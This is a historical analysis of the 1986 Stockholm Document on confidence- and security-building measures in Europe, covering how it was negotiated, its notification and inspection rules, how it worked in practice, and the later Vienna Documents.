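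In their joint statement at Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev noted progress at only one arms negotiation, Stockholm. Verification was now on the agreed agenda, but the agenda did not specify what verification would involve, so the Soviet Union had not yet accepted any inspections.

### The superpowers stall and Europe steps in

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the same statement he dropped the demand for notice of naval exercises, which had been a serious obstacle for the United States. Reagan shared the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons but suspected propaganda, with some reason. Kosaka cites an account in which Soviet officers drafted the nuclear plan to be bold enough for their new leader and unrealistic enough for the West to reject. According to Hotta, Gorbachev also announced initiatives that spring while his government's negotiating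 conduct changed little.

Relations worsened after American aircraft bombed Libya on 15 April and the Soviet government cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers. The two sides in Geneva remained far apart in their basic approach to cutting strategic forces, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986). The British ambassador in Stockholm, Michael Edes, reported in late May that most diplomats there put the chance of an agreement at 50 per cent or less. The conference had to finish by 19 September.

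Western European governments had several reasons to rescue the Stockholm conference. They feared that the superpowers would settle European questions without them. Genscher also told his colleagues in February that removing nuclear weapons from Europe would make the Soviet advantage in conventional forces more important. Then, on 27 May, the Berne experts' meeting on human contacts, which the Madrid document had arranged, failed after American delegates vetoed a compromise at the last minute. The West German government had hoped the meeting would help families divided by the inner-German border, and it did not want Stockholm to end the same way.

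British officials had drafted a compromise by 17 June, and West German officials completed a fuller one by 25 June. Both raised the proposed notification threshold from 6,000 troops to 10,000. The Germans also proposed dropping NATO's demand for regular information about forces and the limits on exercises that the neutral states wanted, and providing more information on air and sea activities. The British suggested concessions on inspections, while the Germans proposed stronger rights for invited observers as a substitute for inspections. The two governments merged their drafts, and French and American diplomats agreed to the result in principle on 7 July. By mid-July, all of NATO had endorsed it and the British and West German ambassadors had given it to Grinevsky.

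The Western allies had insisted on verification since 1980, but the compromise they now proposed did not include on-site inspection. Kosaka writes that the Americans considered inspection indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with their agreement in principle to this package. Perhaps they expected to raise inspection again. By the time Grinevsky received the package, Soviet leaders had already discussed conceding more than it required.

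### Gorbachev overrules the General Staff

Gorbachev had been pressing his diplomats for results. On 28 May he told a closed meeting at the Foreign Ministry that they must quickly learn to turn ideas into concrete actions, in a speech later published as *У переломной черты* (1986) ("At the Turning Point"). Two weeks later he argued in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, for working with West Germany. He said that Europe offered the Soviet Union large reserves and that Soviet actions there also influenced the United States, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's record of the meeting, *Заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986).

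By Kosaka's account, Gorbachev brought Grinevsky to a Politburo meeting on 26 June to discuss the Stockholm negotiations, which was highly unusual for an ambassador of his rank. Grinevsky argued for accepting on-site inspection. Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov in 1984, opposed it, but Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky.

Kosaka takes the date from Hotta's article and from *Making Peace* (2009), the memoir that Grinevsky wrote with Lynn Hansen, the deputy head of the American delegation. The account of the confrontation therefore comes at least partly from Grinevsky, who won it. Lundin, who also draws on the memoir, says only that in 1986 the leadership gave the military harsh instructions to accept inspections. The sequence of events does fit late June, because German officials still considered inspection out of reach on 25 June and Kosaka finds Soviet hints of a change only after the 26th.

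The argument in Moscow continued after the ruling. Hotta describes a "quiet war" between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff, which led Soviet officials to improvise much of their position. Akhromeyev was chief of the General Staff, so sending him to Stockholm to announce the concession gave Western delegations little reason to doubt that he spoke for the Soviet armed forces, as they might have doubted a diplomat. It also made it harder for his officers to disown the promise later.

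### Quotas, aircraft and troop numbers

With three weeks left, delegates still had to agree on how often a state must accept inspectors, whose aircraft the inspectors would use, and the minimum size of exercise that the host had to announce.

| Dispute | NATO's position | Warsaw Pact's position | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | A limit on how many each state may request | A limit of one or two a year on how many each state must accept | Each state must accept up to three a year |
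| Aircraft | Supplied by the inspecting state, later by a neutral one | Supplied by the inspected state | "Chosen by mutual agreement" |
| Notification threshold | 6,000 troops, then 10,000 | 20,000 ground troops in early 1985 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

The argument over numbers was about the size of the two alliances. NATO had sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact had seven. If every state could request, say, two inspections a year, NATO members could make thirty-two requests and direct most of them at the Soviet Union. Negotiators called this an active quota. The East wanted a passive quota, which limited how many inspections each state had to receive, so the Soviet Union would know the most it could face however many governments asked. British and Soviet officials settled on a passive quota and raised it to three to satisfy the West. Soviet officers thus had to accept the principle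 of inspection, but only three inspections a year across a territory stretching to the Urals.

The aircraft mattered because inspectors could not cover large areas from the ground. Soviet officials feared that a Western plane would be used to spy. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported on 2 September that NATO governments feared the host would supply a defective plane to thwart the inspection. Diplomats thought the dispute might wreck the agreement. NATO suggested neutral aircraft, but the East refused. West German diplomats then supplied the deliberately vague formula in the table. The formula required both sides to agree, so a host could insist on its own plane. Barry evidently understood it that way, because he told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that neutral aircraft would have been more credible than those of the inspected state.

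Meanwhile, Western European ministers worried as much about Washington as about Moscow. On 9 September the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, went to Washington to tell Shultz and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that the West could not risk another failure like Berne. Relations between the superpowers were bad again because each had arrested one of the other's citizens as a spy. *Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986) records that on 22 September, the day the Stockholm conference closed, Soviet leaders discussed the arrested American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, and whether the affair would prevent a summit in Reykjavik.

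The size threshold for notifying exercises was the last issue settled, and it took the conference past its deadline. On Friday 19 September, delegates stopped the clock in the hall, as they had at Madrid, so that the day would not officially end and they could keep negotiating without a new mandate. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the threshold had been the main dispute for three days and that negotiators resolved it on Sunday the 21st. The conference formally adopted the document on Monday the 22nd, though it is dated the 19th. Kosaka writes that the clock was stopped "two days earlier" than the conclusion, which is correct if one counts from Sunday's agreement.

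The agreed figure of 13,000 troops is exactly halfway between NATO's original 6,000 and the Warsaw Pact's 20,000. Lundin says each side had opened with proposals it would itself have found difficult to carry out, in order to leave room for such a compromise. Sources disagree about who arranged it. Kosaka credits a group of five ambassadors, from Britain, West Germany, Norway, Poland and the Soviet Union, and says London and Bonn led on all three disputes. The newspaper's reporter in Stockholm emphasised meetings between Barry and Grinevsky on the Sunday morning. Both groups probably mattered, since the Europeans could draft a compromise but could not commit the United States to it.

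### Why Soviet leaders changed course

Gorbachev's explanation was political will. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports his remark that states with political will could agree on security even in a complex situation. This does not explain how he imposed his will on officers who thought inspections were dangerous.

According to Hotta, the Soviet Union accepted inspections because Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky worked together to stifle opposition from the armed forces and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Until then, the General Staff's control over the terms of any agreement had stood in the way. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that nobody in the Politburo opposed arms talks when Gorbachev came to power, but the General Staff and the diplomats who shared its concerns dominated arms control policy. To get a different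 result, Gorbachev therefore had to bring in advice from elsewhere, which he did when Grinevsky appeared before the Politburo.

This explanation also fits the timing. NATO had been asking for inspections since January 1984, and the Soviet Union changed its answer within about two months of Gorbachev's ruling. The explanation does not show why he chose to use his authority on a conference about troop exercises.

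Kosaka argues that Western European governments kept the talks going and made an agreement look attainable. They arranged the ministerial opening in 1984, and in 1986 they offered compromises while the superpowers were barely negotiating. Gorbachev's remarks of 13 June, about Europe as a way of influencing the United States, support the idea that he saw value in a bargain with these governments. But European pressure does not explain why he accepted inspections, because the Europeans had stopped insisting on them. Barry's testimony has the same weakness, because it credits allied unity with winning many essential points, "especially the concept of inspection", although the allies had united in July around a package without it.

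Gorbachev may have made his decision before he saw the package or knew how far NATO would compromise, but he certainly knew by mid-July, and Akhromeyev still made his announcement six weeks later. Gorbachev most likely accepted inspections for their effect abroad. He had promised more openness, Grinevsky told reporters in Stockholm, "and this is a real step with our inspection agreement". Reagan had dismissed Gorbachev's disarmament plan as propaganda, so Gorbachev needed to do something that Western governments had always said the Soviet Union would refuse. Allowing three inspections of conventional forces a year was a fairly small concession that met this need, especially as NATO had dropped its demand for regular data on Soviet units.

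A rival explanation treats the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 as decisive. On this view, Soviet leaders learned from the disaster that secrecy could endanger lives at home and damage trust abroad, and so became more willing to let inspectors in. The timing is suggestive, since the accident came two months before the Politburo meeting. Gorbachev was also furious with the officials responsible. Chernyaev (1986), in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session*, records him complaining on 3 July that an expert's earlier warning had been suppressed and that the authorities did not even have enough instruments to measure radiation. His anger may have made him less inclined to accept a marshal's word that secrecy was necessary.

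Hotta nevertheless rejects the claim that Chernobyl was decisive, and the negotiating record mostly supports Hotta. The superpowers had already put verification on the agenda in September 1985, and Gorbachev had made his concession on naval exercises in January. A month after the explosion, diplomats in Stockholm were more pessimistic than they had been the previous autumn. After two months, Akhromeyev still opposed inspections, and officials in Bonn still assumed the Soviet Union would refuse them. The accident may have strengthened Gorbachev's case in Moscow, but he would still have had to overrule his generals.

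Hotta's account of why the Soviet Union accepted inspections is the most convincing, and Kosaka's best explains why there was still an agreement to add them to. While Chernenko was leader, European mediation from the spring of 1984 to December produced working groups but did not shift the Soviet position on inspection. That took a new leader, Gorbachev, who Lundin points out came to power partly by chance, after several elderly predecessors died in quick succession. But if the conference had collapsed in 1984 along with the other talks, Gorbachev would have had to start again on definitions, thresholds and working groups that thirty-five governments had needed more than two years to negotiate.

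## What did the Stockholm Document require?

The thirty-five states adopted the Stockholm Document in September 1986, and it took effect on 1 January 1987. It has 104 numbered paragraphs, and the full text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). Under paragraph 101 the measures are "politically binding", and the Helsinki phrase "voluntary basis" does not appear.

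Paragraphs 9 to 27 restate the promise not to use force. In paragraph 12 the states promise to avoid "any manifestation of force" meant to make another state give up its sovereign rights, and in paragraph 15 they extend the general promise to their own allies. That wording closely fits the Soviet exercises around Poland, but a government accused of breaking the promise could deny that it had any such intention. The rules from paragraph 29 onwards mostly concern things that outsiders can count, such as troops, tanks and days.

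### Six weeks' notice

Under paragraph 29, a state must notify all the others in writing at least 42 days before a large military activity begins. Under paragraph 31, a land exercise requires notice if it involves at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or 300 battle tanks, and the forces form a division or at least two brigades or regiments under a single command. Amphibious landings and parachute drops require notice from 3,000 troops. Air forces have no separate threshold, but the notice for a land exercise must include them if its planners expect 200 or more aircraft sorties.

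Paragraph 31 also covers movements, which Helsinki had left to each state's discretion. A state must give 42 days' notice if it brings 13,000 troops or 300 tanks into Europe from outside, or gathers that many at one place within Europe. This closed the loophole that American advisers had hoped to use for Reforger, since calling an exercise a movement no longer exempted it from notice.

The host state had to give notice even if all the troops were foreign (paragraph 30). West Germany, for example, had to announce American exercises on its territory, and the United States also had to announce them if its own forces reached the threshold.

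Paragraphs 33 to 37 prescribe a form for the notice. It includes:

- the exercise's name, purpose and level of command
- the number of troops from each country, and the number and type of divisions
- the numbers of tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, heavy guns and helicopters
- the area, with map co-ordinates, and the dates and purpose of each phase

If a government left out an exercise's name and troop numbers, as the Soviet Union had in August 1981, the gaps would now be obvious to the thirty-four other states receiving the form, and any of them could demand a timely clarification under paragraph 98.

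### Observers by right

The host had to invite observers from every other state once an exercise reached 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute drop (paragraph 38). An exercise of 15,000 therefore required notice but no invitations. The OSCE's copy of the text, *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), misprints the 17,000 figure as 7,000.

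The host sends the invitations with the notice, and each state may send two observers, who have diplomatic immunity. Hosts had customarily given observers good meals but little information, so paragraph 53 requires the host to provide a map and daily briefings, show observers the main combat units directly and, "whenever possible", let them visit some units and talk to commanders and troops. Observers should see enough to confirm that the exercise is not threatening and that it matches the notice.

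The host still kept considerable control. Observers followed its programme and guides, and it could keep them away from restricted sites. They could bring their own binoculars, but only if the host examined and approved them.

### The calendar and the two-year forecast

By 15 November each year, every state must send the others a calendar of the notifiable activities it plans for the following year (paragraph 55). Each entry gives the activity's expected size, area, purpose and duration, and a 14-day period within which it will start. By the same date, each state must report any activity of more than 40,000 troops planned for the year after that (paragraph 59).

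The document backs these duties with two bans. A state may not hold an activity of more than 40,000 troops unless it listed the activity in the calendar on time (paragraph 61). For an activity of more than 75,000 troops, it must also have given a forecast two years ahead (paragraph 60). In SIPRI (1988), Jane Sharp describes these rules as a compromise between the Warsaw Pact, which wanted to limit the size of exercises, and NATO, which was reluctant to accept any constraint. The document sets no maximum size, so a state could hold an exercise with 200,000 troops if it announced this far enough ahead.

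As an example, suppose a state wanted to start an exercise of 45,000 troops on 1 September 1989.

| Deadline | What the state had to do | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1987 | Report the exercise in its two-year forecast | 59 |
| 15 November 1988 | List it in the calendar for 1989 | 55 and 61 |
| 21 July 1989 | Send the full notice and invite observers | 29 and 39 |

Paragraph 43 of the Stockholm Document gives other governments 21 days to reply to an invitation, so they had until 11 August 1989 to answer one sent on 21 July. Under the Helsinki rules, a single notice by 11 August would have been enough.

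Some deadlines were stricter than others. If the government first planned the exercise in the spring of 1988, it could still hold it, because the ban on activities without a two-year forecast began at 75,000 troops. But if it left the exercise out of the calendar in November 1988, it had to reduce it to 40,000 troops or postpone it. States could add smaller exercises during the year, though under paragraph 62 they should add as few as possible.

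The long deadlines made it harder to use an exercise to pressure a neighbour. The Stockholm rules would have required the Soviet Union to forecast the Zapad exercise of 1981, which involved about 100,000 troops, by 15 November 1979, nine months before Polish workers formed Solidarity. If Soviet planners already had Zapad in mind by then, as they may well have, the rules would have allowed it. But the Soviet Union could not have added the exercise in response to events in Poland without openly breaking a commitment.

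### How an inspection worked

Inspections addressed the risk that a state might hide an exercise or understate its size. Under paragraphs 65 and 66, any state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect that state's territory in Europe. Britain, for example, could make such a request if it suspected that the Soviet Union was holding a large unannounced exercise there.

1. Britain sends a request with its reasons, the co-ordinates of the area it wants to inspect and its preferred point of entry. The area may be no larger than an army-level exercise would need. All the other states learn of the request and the reply.
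2. The Soviet government must reply within 24 hours, and unless it has used up its quota, it must agree. It may object to Britain's reasons, but under paragraph 72 a dispute about them "will not prevent or delay" the inspection.
3. Within 36 hours of the request, the Soviet Union must let the inspectors into the country. There may be up to four of them.
4. The inspectors have 48 hours from their arrival in the area. They may work on the ground, from the air or both, and may split into two groups. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and Soviet officers accompany them throughout.
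5. Britain writes a report and sends a copy to every state.

A host state could conceal a good deal in 36 hours, but it could hardly hide a division and its tanks. Inspectors could also examine any foreign forces in the area, so Soviet officers in West Germany could inspect American troops there. Because every government received the report, small states without satellites learned what the inspectors had seen.

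The document creates no body to judge the findings and sets no penalty. If the British team found 20,000 troops where the Soviet Union had announced none, Britain could publicise the fact and demand an explanation through diplomatic channels.

Inspection was also cheap. The host paid for the visit, apart from any vehicles or aircraft the inspectors supplied, and the inspecting state paid for travel to and from the point of entry. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), Britain spent about £12,000 sending inspectors to Warsaw Pact exercises in 1987 and about £39,300 in 1988. It carried out one inspection in each of those years.

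### Why the quota suited the smaller alliance

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state (paragraphs 67 and 68). The United States could therefore demand only one inspection of the Soviet Union a year.

The limit applied to the inspections a state received, so the number an alliance had to accept depended on how many members it had in Europe. The seven Warsaw Pact states together had to accept at most 21 inspections a year. NATO's fourteen European members had to accept up to 42, while the United States and Canada had to accept none on their own soil because they lay outside the zone. The Warsaw Pact could therefore demand twice as many inspections of NATO members as NATO could demand of Warsaw Pact members. The limit was also the same for every state, whatever its size, so the Soviet Union had to accept no more inspections than Luxembourg.

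A state might have protected itself from further inspections by asking three friendly governments to inspect it early in the year, but Sharp notes that members of the same alliance could not inspect each other. The states dealt with this restriction in statements accompanying the document, not in paragraph 65, which gives every state the right to inspect any other. They also promised not to join or leave alliances to get round the inspection rules. Lachowski describes a 1986 statement that Warsaw Pact countries would not inspect each other. Poland therefore could not inspect a Soviet exercise near its border until November 1990, when Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia indirectly ended the arrangement.

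### What escaped the rules

Paragraph 74 let the host keep inspectors out of sensitive points, military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, even within the area they had chosen to inspect. The host was asked to keep such places few and small, and could not use them to block the inspection of an exercise. But the host's officers decided on the spot what was sensitive, and the inspectors had only 48 hours to dispute their decisions.

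The Stockholm Document covered air and naval activity only when it was part of an activity on land, as the Madrid mandate had specified. A fleet with several aircraft carriers could exercise off Norway without giving notice, unless it landed at least 3,000 troops or supported an exercise ashore that was large enough to require notice. The zone also excluded south-eastern Turkey, near its borders with Syria, Iraq and Iran.

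The exemption for alerts was potentially the most serious gap. Armies test their readiness by ordering troops out of barracks without warning, which they could not do if the state had to notify other governments 42 days ahead. Paragraph 32 therefore lets a state announce such an exercise when the troops begin it. Under paragraph 54, the state must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

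A government preparing an attack could call its first deployment an alert, so the exemption covered the kind of activity other states most needed to know about. The exemption may also have weakened the bans on unforecast exercises, because those bans applied to activities "subject to prior notification" and a government could argue that an alert of any size was not one of these. Russia later used the exemption for very large exercises.

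Inspection was a partial remedy, because alerts were still notifiable and other states could ask to inspect them. If a government sent its request within hours of an alert starting, its inspectors could be in the country on the second day, before the 72 hours were over, provided the host had not used up its inspection quota.

### Notices and observers in practice

States gave notice of 86 activities in the first two years under the Stockholm Document, according to SIPRI (1989), compared with about 100 in more than eight years under the Helsinki rules. Observers attended all 35 of the activities that reached the threshold for observation. According to a British minister's statement in Hansard (1988), the Warsaw Pact held eight exercises large enough to require observers in 1987, and NATO held nine. American officers observed an exercise on Soviet territory that year for the first time since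 1978.

Some hosts did more than the rules required. Finland invited every state to an exercise of 13,000 troops in April 1988, although the threshold was 17,000. In March 1988, observers at an exercise in Czechoslovakia could use their own cameras and dictaphones for most of the programme.

The two clearest lapses came from countries outside the alliances. Austria gave three days' notice of an exercise that began on 16 February 1987, and Yugoslavia gave a few weeks' notice for one that October. No government publicly complained about either lapse, perhaps because nobody saw Austria as a military threat. Eastern observers complained about late Western reporting of exercises in April 1987, but praised their treatment at Franco-German and British exercises that autumn.

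In 1987, NATO members held four alert exercises that were not in the calendar, so Western governments were among the first to use the exemption they had wanted.

The most public dispute concerned Certain Challenge, an American-led exercise in West Germany in September 1988. In December 1986, the United States had forecast 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The calendar a year later gave about 97,000, and 128,500 took part. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia charged that West Germany, as the host, should also have issued a two-year forecast. The American and West German governments rejected this, and SIPRI's analysts agreed that the United States was responsible for the forecast, because only its forces would exceed 40,000.

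A more serious problem was that the exercise ended up more than 70 per cent above the top of the forecast, apparently without breaking any rule, because paragraph 59 requires only "preliminary information" about size. A state could therefore comply with the document's strictest ban even if its forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

### The inspections of 1987–90

American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, near Minsk in the Byelorussian Military District. This was one of the two districts the Soviet Union had named as the site of its Zapad exercise in 1981. British officers inspected a Soviet and East German exercise in September. In October, Soviet officers inspected exercises in Turkey and West Germany.

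SIPRI lists five inspections in 1987 and thirteen in 1988. NATO members carried out nine of these and Warsaw Pact members the other nine, while the neutral and non-aligned states took no part. Each alliance once inspected an activity the other had not announced. In 1981 no government had been able to check the Soyuz-81 exercise in this way.

The Soviet Union and West Germany both reached their annual quota of three inspections in 1988. Britain, Turkey and the United States each inspected the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany each inspected West Germany. If another government had become suspicious of a Soviet exercise that December, the Soviet Union could have refused to let it inspect.

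Inspectors made similar complaints from one visit to the next. Some hosts were slow to start the inspection. NATO teams received radios that were too weak, which made it hard for separated members to keep in touch. Hosts declared places off limits, and inspectors often could not reach enough areas or people to tell clearly how large the exercise was. This last complaint mattered most because the size of an exercise determined whether the host had kept the rules.

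No inspecting state alleged that an exercise differed from its notice, but SIPRI had seen only eight of the eighteen inspection reports (four American, three Soviet and one West German). In Hansard (1989), a British defence minister also said that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document since it came into force.

Inspections continued as the Cold War ended, including one by Soviet officers in Britain from 26 to 28 September 1990 (Hansard, 1990). By then there was much less to inspect. Lachowski counts 48 notifiable activities in 1987, 39 in 1988, 27 in 1989 and 10 in 1990. He attributes the longer-term decline to better relations, smaller armies and a shift towards staff exercises and computer simulations, so little of it was due to the Stockholm rules.

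Lachowski finds no major breach before the end of the Cold War, but he points out that states applied the rules in the benign climate of the Gorbachev years. Sharp called the rules "fair weather" measures, tolerable to armies that were not planning aggression. In these four years no government was massing troops to frighten a neighbour, as the Soviet Union had done in 1981, so the good record is weak evidence of how the rules would have worked in a crisis.

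### Helsinki and Stockholm compared

The table uses the same scale as the Helsinki table. The threshold stays "partly hard" because a planner could split a large exercise into smaller ones under separate commands. The notice period is also "partly hard" because alerts were exempt from it, as is verification because inspectors could be kept out of restricted sites.

| Dimension | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Change in score |
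|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Will" notify, but on "a voluntary basis" | "Politically binding" | Partly hard to hard |
| Threshold | Above 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for landings and parachute drops | Partly hard, but stricter |
| Notice | 21 days, or less for exercises arranged late | 42 days, plus a yearly calendar and a two-year forecast above 40,000 troops; alerts exempt | Partly hard, but stricter |
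| Area | Europe, but only a 250 km strip of the Soviet Union and Turkey | Europe to the Urals, without south-eastern Turkey; sea and air only when linked to activity on land | Partly hard to hard |
| Verification | No provision | Observers from 17,000 troops; inspection on the ground and from the air, except at restricted sites | Soft to partly hard |
| Right of refusal | Unlimited | None for the first three inspections a year, if each comes from a different state | Soft to hard within the quota |

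## What did the Vienna Documents add?

The Madrid mandate left the next follow-up meeting to decide whether the thirty-five states should go on from confidence-building to disarmament. That meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, six weeks after the Stockholm conference closed, and lasted until 19 January 1989. In the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting 1986* (1989), governments welcomed better relations and progress in arms talks, but recorded that they disagreed about how well they had kept their earlier promises.

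The thirty-five CSCE states agreed to open two negotiations side by side in Vienna, one among all of them to build on the Stockholm rules and one among the twenty-three members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact over their conventional forces. The neutral and non-aligned states, which had brokered much of the Madrid text, again had no seat at the talks on cutting forces.

### A treaty for weapons, a promise for exercises

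Both negotiations produced results in November 1990. The two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which is legally binding and limits tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The wider group, reduced to thirty-four states by German unification that October, adopted the first Vienna Document, which is politically binding.

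One likely reason for the difference is what each agreement required governments to do. Lachowski distinguishes "structural" arms control, which deals with the size and make-up of forces, from "operational" measures, which deal with what those forces do. If its neighbour cheats, a government can stop announcing its exercises, but it cannot quickly replace thousands of scrapped tanks. Before scrapping them, it therefore has good reason to want a commitment that also binds its neighbour's future governments.

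The states also wanted rules they could revise easily. Lachowski reports that they kept the measures political even after the Cold War because they regarded confidence-building as a continuing process. The first Vienna Document took effect six weeks after they adopted it, and they replaced it three times in the next nine years. By contrast, the agreement that CFE members signed in 1999 to adapt their treaty had still not entered into force in 2004.

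Neither reason made the choice inevitable. In 1992 the CFE members limited their troop numbers through a politically binding act. The same year, governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which turned Eisenhower's 1955 idea of observation flights into law, although the treaty was meant to increase openness rather than cut forces.

From 1992, governments discussed bringing the two sets of rules together by giving every state roughly the same duties on information, verification and limits. Several neutral and smaller states objected. Sweden and Finland, for example, relied on mobilising reserves and on small, scattered weapons stores in secret locations, so detailed reports might have helped an attacker more than they reassured a neighbour. Delegates suspended the discussion in November 1994, and the two sets of rules stayed separate.

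### What each army had, and where

In July 1986 NATO gave up its demand for regular information about forces to get an agreement at Stockholm. It obtained this information four years later, when the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) required each state to send all the others, by 15 December, a list of its land and air forces in the zone, valid from 1 January.

The list goes down to individual brigades, regiments and air wings. For each land unit, it gives the commanding formation, headquarters location, authorised peacetime strength and numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy guns and helicopters. States also report which major weapons they plan to deploy the following year, and they report their military budget within two months of approving it.

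According to Lachowski, most governments had previously classified this information as top secret. For countries outside the CFE talks, it was the first comprehensive picture of Europe's armies. It also made notices of exercises more useful, since a government that knows where a neighbour's regiments are normally based can more easily tell when they have moved. The information still did not cover warships. The Soviet Union and several neutral states had wanted to include navies, but the United States and its allies blocked this, as they had at Stockholm.

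### How an evaluation visit differed from an inspection

A list of forces reassures other governments only if they can check it. The 1990 document therefore created evaluation visits, which were separate from the inspections agreed at Stockholm.

| | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To look for an unannounced exercise, or check an announced one | To check the reported strength and weapons of a unit |
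| Place | An area the inspecting state chooses | One named unit or formation, normally at its base |
| Warning | Entry within 36 hours of the request | Five days |
| Length | Up to 48 hours | Up to 12 hours, within one working day |
| Team | Up to four inspectors | Up to two members |
| Yearly quota | Three for every state | One for every 60 units reported, up to 15 |

The visitors begin with a briefing by the unit's commander. Officers of the host state then accompany them to see the unit's troops and major weapons in their normal places. Afterwards, the visitors send a report to every government. They may use binoculars and dictaphones, but the text does not give them the inspectors' right to use cameras. When they visit the headquarters of a larger formation, such as a division, they have no right to look at the regiments under that formation.

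Unlike the inspection quota, the quota for evaluation visits grew with the size of a state's forces. A state that reported 60 units had to accept one evaluation visit a year, while a state that reported 300 units had to accept five. No government could use more than a fifth of another's quota, so the United States could make up to three visits a year to a country with the maximum quota of fifteen.

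States kept some ways of avoiding a visit. A host could declare a unit unavailable up to five times a year, for a total of 30 days. If the unit was away, the host had to explain why and for how long, and the visitors could still inspect its empty base. A dishonest host might also use the five days' warning to borrow tanks from a nearby regiment. But the visitors chose which unit to see, so a government that falsified figures for its whole army would have had to prepare for a visit almost anywhere.

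At first the visits covered only active units, meaning those with more than 15 per cent of their combat strength. Switzerland, Sweden and the Soviet Union relied heavily on mobilisation and worried that the new rules would restrict their defences. In 1992 the states opened reserve units to visits too, but only while they were temporarily active.

### Asking about an unusual activity

The Stockholm rules covered exercises above a fixed size. In 1990 the states added a procedure for troop activities that worried a neighbour, whatever the number of troops. Norway, for example, could have used it in 1991 if it had noticed that Soviet brigades near its border had left their barracks without explanation.

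1. Norway could send the Soviet government a request for an explanation, giving the cause of its concern and, as far as possible, the location. Every other state would receive a copy.
2. The Soviet government had 48 hours to answer the questions and add any other relevant information. Its reply also went to everyone.
3. If the reply did not satisfy Norway, it could demand a meeting with the Soviet Union within another 48 hours. The Soviet side could invite other interested states.
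4. Norway could also call a meeting of all the states within 48 hours, at the new Conflict Prevention Centre, a small office in Vienna. The states involved had promised to attend.

A worried government could thus bring its neighbour before a meeting of all the CSCE states in about four days, without using up an inspection or showing that anyone had broken a rule. The procedure also applied to readiness alerts, which the Stockholm Document had exempted from advance notice.

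But the activity had to be "unusual and unscheduled" and "militarily significant", terms the text did not define. When some states wanted an emergency meeting in January 1991 about Soviet actions in the Baltic republics, Soviet delegates replied that the measures concerned only threats between states. Even when a meeting took place, the government in question did not have to withdraw its troops or let anyone visit them.

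The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) added visits to places where military activity was causing concern. Governments were only "encouraged to invite, at their discretion", much the same language as in the softest parts of the Final Act. The 1999 version let either side call the meeting of all states, which could recommend measures to the governments involved, but those governments still decided whether to comply.

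### The network and the yearly meeting

Under the Stockholm rules, governments sent notices and requests through their embassies. The 1990 document added a direct computer link between capitals, with a contact point in each that could receive messages at any hour. The Netherlands set up the network, which began operating in November 1991.

By the end of 1992, 27 of the 53 states had joined the network. Some lacked the money or equipment, and a few smaller countries did not intend to connect. Lachowski says the states with the most important information were already connected, so the absence of the others mattered less than it might seem. By the end of 2003, 47 states were using the network, and a modernised system had cut the time to send a message to everyone from as much as 30 minutes to about 30 seconds.

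The states also agreed to meet every year to discuss how they were applying the measures. Until then they had mainly done this at follow-up meetings, where disputes over human rights could crowd out military questions, as they had at Belgrade. The first yearly meeting, in November 1991, lasted five days and dealt only with confidence-building. Delegates could question one another about missing or inaccurate reports but had no power to penalise anyone.

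Many reports arrived late or not at all, so in 1998 the states agreed on a system of reminders. The Conflict Prevention Centre would write to states two months before a deadline, and a state that missed it would have two weeks to explain why and give a new date. This sanction was modest, but it made it harder for a state to claim that it had forgotten to report.

### Lower thresholds and a larger zone

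The 1990 document kept Stockholm's notification threshold but tightened its rule on very large exercises. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had forecast it two years ahead. Under the Stockholm rule, this requirement had applied only above 75,000 troops.

In March 1992 the states lowered the notification threshold by about a third and, for the first time, limited how often a state could hold large exercises.

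| Version | Notice of a land exercise | Observers at a land exercise | Main limit on exercises above 40,000 troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | Must be in the yearly calendar; two-year forecast compulsory above 75,000 |
| Vienna, 1990 | Same | Same | Two-year forecast compulsory above 40,000 |
| Vienna, 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | One every two years |
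| Vienna, 1994 | Adds 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns | Adds the same | Same as 1992 |
| Vienna, 1999 | Same as 1994 | Same as 1994 | One every three years |
| Vienna, 2011 | Same as 1994 | Same as 1994 | Same as 1999 |

From 1992 a state could also hold at most six exercises a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, and no more than three exercises with over 13,000 troops at the same time. Exercises still had no maximum size, but a state that massed more than 40,000 troops at a frontier as a warning one year could not do so again the next.

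During the Cold War, Western governments had pressed for lower thresholds to expose Warsaw Pact exercises. After it ended, Eastern European and neutral states wanted them lower still because they worried about a security vacuum east of NATO. NATO members now resisted, arguing that lower thresholds would interfere with daily training. The 1992 figures were a compromise.

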